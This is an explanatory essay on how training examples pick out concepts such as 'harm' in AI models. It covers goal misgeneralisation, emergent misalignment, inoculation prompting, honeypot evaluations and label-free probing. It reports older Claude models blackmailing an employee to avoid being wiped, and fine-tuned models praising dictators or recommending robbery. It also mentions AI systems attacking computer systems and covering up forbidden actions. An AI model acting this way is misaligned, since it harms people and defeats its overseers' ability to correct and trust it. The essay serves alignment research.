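Twenty labelled cases are consistent with many meanings of "harm", but a trained model will still respond to the twenty-first in a particular way. An experimenter can therefore train a model on a narrow set of examples, test it on a different kind of case and see which meaning it acts on. One of the best-known experiments of this kind used a video game.

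### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal, is called goal misgeneralisation.

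There was nothing wrong with the reward. But in the training levels, an agent reached the coin exactly when it reached the end, so for every training run $\tau$

$$R_{\text{coin}}(\tau)=R_{\text{end}}(\tau),$$

and no number of such levels could favour one goal over the other. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and later collected a randomly placed coin 59.1 per cent of the time. That sounds respectable, but a baseline agent managed 55.5 per cent. The trained agent was mostly running into the coin on its way to the right.

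Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so the main failure was in which concept the examples picked out. It is less clear whether the original agents had any concept of the coin. They started with no knowledge of the world, so the same levels had to both teach the concept and pick it out. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave high estimates near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible.

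They also found that the critic's estimates did not match the moves the actor chose. In levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor moved the character through it all 114 times it got there. The critic and the actor had learned different goals from the same training. The designers' model could have a similar split if it classified a debt collector's letter as harm but wrote it anyway.

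In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Yellow thing" and "line" fitted the training equally well, so the preference came from how the agents learn. This resembles the idea that some properties are more eligible to be referred to than others, except that here the agents favoured the property that was easier for them to learn, which may not be the more natural one.

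### Six thousand pieces of bad code

A language model has already learned many concepts from text, so a few examples might only have to pick one out. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that examples can pick out a concept nobody intended. They fine-tuned (trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", using "misalignment" in the AI safety sense.

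The misalignment was broad, but most answers did not show it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, and 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance. In their most informative control, Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests to say it was for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

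Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct sets did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Mild misalignment appeared when only 25 per cent of the health answers were wrong, while the figure for code was 75 per cent.

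Reinforcement learning also produced the broad trait, even though the training signal was only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the trait was "easy to specify" because the model already represented it.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) used eight examples rather than six thousand, which is closer to the designers' situation. It put the examples, all reckless financial or sporting advice, in Gemini 3.1 Pro's prompt with no fine-tuning, and asked the model questions on unrelated subjects. How far the harm spread depended on how the prompt framed the examples as well as on their content.

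Other training data can also prevent the spread. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six small models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one became noticeably misaligned, at 18 per cent, and the paper attributes the limited spread to the chat data. The effect varies between questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used the model's internal states before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards.

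### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that training treats the examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. Suppose there are three possible authors: a helpful one, a malicious one, and one who is decent in every way except for writing insecure code. Before training, the model gives them probabilities of 98.9, 1 and 0.1 per cent. The helpful author would almost never produce the examples $E$, so thousands of them rule that author out. For the other two,

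$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid E)}{P(\text{bad coder}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{malicious})}{P(E\mid\text{bad coder})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{bad coder})} .$$

If the malicious author and the bad coder would write such code equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the malicious author stays ten times as likely as the bad coder however many examples there are. If the requests mention a security course, all three authors would supply the code, and the helpful author's probability stays at 98.9 per cent.

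Real training is messier than this, since most of GPT-4o's answers stayed acceptable. Nadaf contrasts the explanation with another, in which training adjusts parts of the network that also happen to control unrelated behaviour. The two explanations differ on whether the broad trait exists in the model before fine-tuning.

There is good evidence that models extend these values by drawing on kinds of characters they learned from text. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4o's internal states into features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features in four openly available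 models that also produced misalignment when added and suppressed it when subtracted. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the trait before any fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter model processed the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of them as careful. Because the text was identical, any difference in the model's internal states had to come from the description. Removing the directions of these differences throughout a fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the model without fine-tuning raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow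 behaviour, so it did not block only the broad one.

In emergent misalignment, then, the concept is present and strongly affects behaviour. The failure is that the examples select something much broader than "writes insecure code".

The same property makes the damage easy to reverse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, its misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Using a similar number of good answers to health questions instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. The health examples had apparently restored the model's helpful character without correcting the way it wrote code.

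### The same examples with a different explanation

The security-course control suggests that a stated reason can change what examples teach. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Inoculation Prompting* by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits and used them on other subjects. In another version, the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" but kept the answers the same. When they left the instruction out at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect.

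The method also works on insecure code. Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" only during training greatly reduced broad misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. A milder instruction that described the model as a coder whose work often contains subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors did not. Because the examples were identical and both instructions were about code, this comparison isolates the effect of the explanation's content well.

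Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the examples less surprising. If the prompt already explains the bad code, training should change the model's general character less. This fits the three-author example, where the security course explains the code without a malicious author. It also helps explain their odd finding that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some misalignment. The "malicious, evil" instruction reduced this misalignment too, which suggests that training had linked strange tastes to bad character.

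In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models in four settings with instructions that requested the unwanted behaviour. In one setting, they requested code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the useful skill. The instructions that most strongly produced the behaviour before training worked best.

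However, an explanation doesn't remove the unwanted concept. Tan and colleagues still got broadly misaligned answers when they told the trained model "You write insecure code". *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the behaviour can also return under unrelated prompts. The effect of an explanation may also depend on the model. When Nadaf repeated the security-course comparison on the 14-billion-parameter model, the insecure-code versions gave 1.8 to 5.2 per cent misaligned answers and the security-course versions gave 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so the explanation had no visible benefit. The first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misalignment without the explanation, but this difference did not show up in the answers.

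### From advice to conduct

In most of these experiments, researchers taught models something bad and measured how far it spread. In May 2026, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Teaching Claude Why*, in which they tried to make good behaviour spread instead.

They tested it with honeypots, which are staged chances to gain an advantage by doing something wrong. In one, Claude is working through a company's emails when it learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe Claude. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed him. These models often wrote in their reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail" and then put the assigned goal first. They had the concept and had more or less applied it to the case, but it didn't control what they did.

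The obvious remedy was to train on similar cases in which the assistant behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4, and measured the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypots:

| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
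| The same, with more cases | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows come closest to separating the effect of examples from the effect of reasons. The assistant declined the temptation in both sets, but in the third row it also explained which values were at stake. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference in results, since a repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each set gave similar results. But the answers in the third row came from a model instructed to be honest, open or deferential to people, and these instructions may have changed other things besides the amount of reasoning. The comparison shows that the good action alone taught little, and suggests that the reasons account for most of the improvement.

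In the advice set, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user faces the temptation, and the assistant only gives advice. Yet training Claude on this set reduced its own misbehaviour by the same amount as training it on 28 times as much material about cases like the test. Training on the advice set also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many kinds of behaviour, while training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits.

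Giving advice was not enough by itself. In the final step of preparing the set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which *Claude's Constitution* describes as a detailed account of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training. The rewriting could have improved the reasons, the advice or both, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

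It is also unclear what went wrong with the test-like cases. The model may have learned something as narrow as "don't take this kind of bait", which would be a failure of selection. Or it may have had the right concept, but the training made that concept affect its behaviour only in situations of that kind. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to ask the model to judge the audit cases as well as act in them. The successes could also have come from the model getting better at recognising a staged test. Improvement on a broad audit makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an audit is also staged.

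Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles without demonstrations, using documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail or the other honeypots, but a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Rewriting the documents as questions and answers worsened the model's recall of the constitution, but had less effect on its answers to open-ended questions about its values.

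Even this training did not fully connect the principles to the model's own behaviour. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Both results suggest a failure of influence, in which the model has learned the values but associates them with a particular character it doesn't always play.

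### How well does this training usually carry over?

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that AI alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had recently called generalisation the "fundamental challenge" of AI alignment (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Alignment and distrust*).

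This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*. The advice set was the best of many that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and the most obvious training only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent. They also warn that their tests cover a limited number of situations. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement about many training efforts, so we can't tell from it whether the concept, its selection or its influence is usually at fault. A problem with either selection or influence could explain a change confined to narrow contexts.

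Some targeted training does carry over beyond the tests used to develop it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. For each problem, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. The best methods also reduced the problem on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long audit conversations and in larger models. But this is transfer between tests of the same problem, whereas Lindsey was describing a whole character, which has to carry over to situations that nobody has listed.

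*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that models also often state a principle correctly and then ignore it. The paper describes training that makes a model's stated principles and behaviour agree, either by changing the behaviour to fit the principle or by changing the stated principle to fit the behaviour. Only the first would help the designers. If their model says that threatening debtors is harm but writes threatening letters anyway, the second kind of training could make it consistent by teaching it to say that threats are harmless.

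## Which examples should be chosen, and how can errors be found?

In CoinRun, no number of the original training levels could separate "get the coin" from "reach the end". The designers' twenty cases could fail in the same way, and simple arithmetic gives the odds. If two readings of "harm" differ on a share $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ random examples include at least one of those cases is

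$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

| Share of cases on which the readings differ | Chance that 20 random examples include one | Random examples needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 90 |
| 1% | 18% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 4,600 |

A difference of 0.1 per cent may still matter, since a model that handles a million requests a day would receive a thousand on which the readings disagree. But if the designers can find one of these cases and label it correctly, that single example is enough to distinguish the readings.

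Random examples are also a poor choice when harm is rare. If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of twenty random ones is harmful.

### Finding the disputed cases

One way to find disputed cases is to write down rival readings and look for cases that divide them. Here are three readings of "harm":

| Case | Bodily injury | Any injury or loss | Injury or loss without consent |
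|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a well | harm | harm | harm |
| Defrauding a pensioner | not harm | harm | harm |
| Breaking a boxer's nose in a match | harm | harm | not harm |

Labelling the fraud and the broken nose is enough to pick out one of the three readings, so also labelling the poisoned well adds no information. In the same way, an anchor for "cold" added no information once "hot" already had an anchor.

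This only works for readings that someone has thought of. To find others, the designers could train several models on the same twenty labels, run them on a large pool of unlabelled cases, and label the cases where the models disagree. Choosing examples for what their labels will reveal is called active learning, and using a group of models to choose them is called query by committee.

Choosing which cases to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 1,000 cases are ranked from trivial to grave, and we only need to find where harm begins. Labelling the middle case rules out half of the possible answers, and repeating this with the cases that remain finds the boundary in ten labels. Labelling twenty cases at random would leave about 90 undecided on average. But choosing carefully hardly helps if there are 1,000 rival readings and each differs from the intended one on a different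 single case, because each label then rules out at most one reading. Value words probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

The choice of examples made a large difference in the earlier experiments with CoinRun and in Xu and Kanan's colour matching, but hardly any when Artetxe and colleagues matched English with Italian from different sets of 25 words. That last experiment measured average accuracy over a whole vocabulary, though, which would hardly change if two neighbouring words were swapped.

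Disputed cases are often hard to judge, so their labels are more likely to be wrong. If a labeller gets 10 per cent of them wrong, using a single label will lead to the wrong reading 10 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of three independent labels reduces this to 2.8 per cent.

### When nobody can label the case

The designers can label a disputed case only if they can judge it, which nobody can do in a problem that Paul Christiano posed in 2020. A language model trains on plenty of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them, and becomes fluent in both. In some sense it has what it needs to translate, but nobody can judge its translations because no person speaks both languages. Christiano wanted a way to train the model to "try its best", which includes admitting uncertainty. For example, it might explain that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like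 a frog.

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the two bodies of text contain enough information to determine a translation. Even if they do, Christiano's problem would remain, because people would still need a way to reward the model for translating correctly.

Human feedback doesn't provide this, because someone who knows no Klingon can't say which of two English explanations is better. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, has a related problem. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other claims "minor success". They can cite passages that use the word, but each is weak evidence, so the judge would have to weigh a great many. The debaters would also have to agree on what the rest of each passage means, which may be no easier than the original question.

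Christiano's proposal, which he called a "vague hope", was to train a second model as a helper. A person who knows no Klingon tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text, using the helper's explanations of what the phrases mean. Training rewards the helper when the person predicts well. Afterwards, the person uses the helper to judge proposed translations, and those judgements train the translator.

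Readers suggested alternatives and raised objections:

- Two debaters could each write a whole dictionary, and a judge could test both on a random passage. Christiano thought this was close to his own proposal but too expensive to repeat, and pointed out that a person with a Spanish dictionary is still a mediocre translator.
- The model could complete a sentence that begins by saying what researchers concluded about a Klingon phrase. At best, Christiano replied, this would predict what human researchers would conclude, so it wouldn't take anyone beyond what people could work out.
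- The helper might give false explanations that still lead to good predictions. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could say that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza.

The last objection is the most serious. Christiano accepted that his scheme depends on favouring some helpers over others in advance, since otherwise the helper could be another copy of the Klingon model. He thought a rough preference for helpers that explain what terms mean might be enough for translation, but he had no convincing method for the general case.

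The designers are in a better position for most requests because they can read and judge them. But they would face the Klingon problem if their model classed a contract as harmful because it would affect a supplier in ways that nobody at the company could trace.

### Translating there and back

Translating a sentence into Klingon and back can reveal some errors without labels, but it can't detect consistent swaps, however many words they affect. For example, a translator that exchanges the Klingon words for great and minor success in both directions will still return "great success" unchanged. The cycle-consistency loss in vec2vec has the same weakness.

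In Dhimoila and colleagues' tests on their vision models, this check would have rejected a good translator and accepted several bad ones. Autoencoders trained to reproduce each vector and to preserve it on a round trip, but given no pairs, scored 0.072 on translation and 0.000 on concept consistency, no better than making no attempt to connect the models. All but one of the systems they measured had round-trip scores between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exception scored only 0.121, although it had trained on known pairs and its translation score of 0.728 was among the best.

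One reader of Christiano's problem suggested a stricter check that measures how probable the translated text is under a model trained on Klingon, much as Goldwasser and colleagues do in their theory. This would catch swaps that produce nonsense but would be much less likely to catch a swap of "great" and "minor", because both words fit most of the same sentences.

Another kind of check would predict, before any matching, whether the two spaces are similar enough to match. Schnaus and colleagues found that similarity of shape, measured by CKA, accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in how well their method worked across pairs of models from seven scientific fields. But computing CKA requires known pairs, and they say that nobody can yet tell reliably from unpaired data whether a match will succeed. The fit of the finished match is also an unreliable guide, because the wrong maps for medical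 scans and molecules fitted better than the right ones.

### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers have studied label-free methods most closely for the concept of truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out which statements a language model represents as true, whatever it says in its answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works like this:

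1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's internal vectors for the two texts, $u_i$ and $v_i$. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from each $u_i$ and the average "No" vector from each $v_i$, so that the difference between the two words doesn't dominate.
3. Train a probe, which is a small classifier that turns a vector $x$ into a probability $p(x)$ of being true. The training minimises

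$$\sum_i\Bigl(\bigl[p(u_i)-(1-p(v_i))\bigr]^2+\min\{p(u_i),p(v_i)\}^2\Bigr).$$

4. Answer each question by averaging $p(u_i)$ and $1-p(v_i)$.

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy both conditions.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes trained on labels. In one model, a prefix full of absurd answers cut the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not reduce the probe's accuracy.

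The method doesn't determine which side is "true". If a probe meets both conditions perfectly, so does the same probe with every probability reversed. Burns and colleagues reported whichever version was more accurate, which requires labels, though one reliable label would usually be enough. They also described a way to identify the sides without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, which shows which side is false. Exchanging true and false throughout would turn "and" into "or", so this approach depends on already knowing which word means "and".

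### Anything can be consistent

The reversed probe is not the only rival. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups can satisfy the conditions perfectly. Let $h(q_i)$ be 1 if question $i$ has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number, and set

$$p(u_i)=h(q_i),\qquad p(v_i)=1-h(q_i).$$

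The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that training will find it or that a simple probe could compute the same probabilities. The probe that training finds depends on factors such as which features stand out most in the model's vectors.

Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The label-free methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. Two simpler methods and many of the contrast-consistent probes sorted the prompts by the added word instead.

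Real data is unlikely to have "Banana" added to it, so another test used a more natural distraction. Each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a further test, the prompt described Alice as always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her opinion on the case in question. Almost half the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, though they still did well on other topics. They differed from the probes that answered correctly only in their random starting points.

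Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same weakness, because a model that predicts text well probably represents what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs can be consistent too. This is the *qua* problem again, since "true" and "what Alice thinks is true" can both pass a consistency test. But probes trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, which should somewhat reassure the designers.

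### A warning sign, and its limits

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a partial warning sign that needs no labels. They replaced the training with a calculation that scores every direction $t$ in the model's space. Up to a constant factor, the score is

$$-\sum_i (u_i\cdot t)(v_i\cdot t),$$

which is high when the two answers to a question lie far out on opposite sides. If the questions isolate one feature, a single direction should score much higher than the rest. On the sets of questions where contrast-consistent search had been unreliable, the top scores were closer together.

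In one of those sets, the task is to pick the more plausible cause or effect of an event. For example, after a man pushes into a queue, "I confronted him" is more plausible than "I smiled at him". Schouten and Bloem looked at the most extreme examples and found that the best-scoring direction separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones, rather than tracking plausibility. The second-best direction did track plausibility, with 70 per cent accuracy.

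A label-free search for "harm" could easily make the same mistake and find unpleasantness instead, because most harms are unpleasant. The warning sign would help only if several directions had similar scores. If the direction for unpleasantness had a clearly better score than the rest, there would be no warning that the search had found the wrong concept.

### When the obvious concept is the right one

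*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports much more encouraging results from having a model label a set of examples itself. A program starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels so that the model can easily predict each one from the others. It also enforces simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

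Models trained on these labels judged truthfulness and mathematics as well as models trained on correct labels did. They were better than models trained on labels from individual people at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Since "harmless" is a value-laden concept, this suggests that the pretrained model already had something close to the ordinary notion of it, and that the examples were enough to bring it out.

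But Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, asked the model only which of two poems was better, and counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the correct answer. The method did no better than guessing. An ordinary notion of harm may be easy to elicit without labels, but designers with an unusual notion have to convey what is unusual about it.

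*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both results. Choosing the labels that are jointly most probable under a pretrained model favours the patterns that are simplest for that model to describe. The paper notes that the whole process is only partly unsupervised, since human text shaped the pretrained model.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. These tests have no feature that stands out more than the intended one, equal numbers of true and false cases, and a definite answer for every case. The team built tests without these advantages and used them to try both label-free methods and probes trained on labels for an easier task.

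When another feature competed with the intended one, most methods followed whichever stood out more. In a test of whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In a test of whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from all but one method matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The prompt stated the intended concept each time, so naming a concept is not always enough to make a method use it.

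The label-free methods were also poor at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones when malicious examples were rare. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, their AUROC was at most 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed sums with political claims about what ought to be done, and they wanted the political claims to score near the middle. With every method, the scores for the political claims were spread almost as widely as the scores for the sums. A confident score therefore doesn't show that a value question has a settled answer.

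Combining many probes helped with some distracting features but did not solve the problem. The members in query by committee may therefore agree on the wrong concept if that concept stands out. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage, because people most want these methods where they have no labels to check them against.

### Choosing and checking anchors

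The results of these separate experiments suggest a procedure for the designers, but none of the studies above tested the whole procedure.

**The designers could first measure how much structure they share with the model.** They could take fifty cases they understand well, judge which ones are most alike, and compare their judgements with the distances between the model's vectors. If a boxing match is closer to an assault in the model's vectors than in the designers' judgements, labelling a few other cases is unlikely to correct this. The sample should include the kinds of case that matter most, because vec2vec worked on ordinary passages and failed on hospital records.

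One or two clear cases, such as the poisoned well, are enough to rule out a reading that completely swaps harm and its opposite. The remaining labels should go to cases where plausible readings differ.

The designers should include near misses, which are pairs of examples that differ in one respect. An injection with consent and the same injection without it are such a pair, and labelling both shows whether consent matters. The designers should also include examples that separate features that usually occur together. A painful vaccination is unpleasant but not harmful in the designers' sense, while a charming swindler's visit is pleasant but harmful. With both in the set, a model can't fit the labels by tracking unpleasantness alone.

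The designers could train ten versions of the model, leaving out a different four of the twenty labelled examples each time, and compare the versions' verdicts on thousands of unlabelled cases. If the verdict on debt collectors' letters changes whenever one particular example is missing, how the model judges those letters depends on that example.

**When the fits disagree about a case, the labels haven't fixed the concept's meaning there.** Averaging the ten verdicts would produce an answer but hide this problem. It is better to label the case, or to have the model refer such cases to a person. Sometimes the designers will disagree among themselves, and they will have to decide what they mean by "harm" before any example can convey it.

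Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence, because all ten versions could share the same bias, as the CoinRun agents did. The designers therefore also need a random sample of labelled cases not used in training. The disputed cases would give a misleading error rate because they are harder than usual. If the model makes no mistakes on 20 random cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 cases without a mistake, and 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000, so random checks are an inefficient way to find rare errors.
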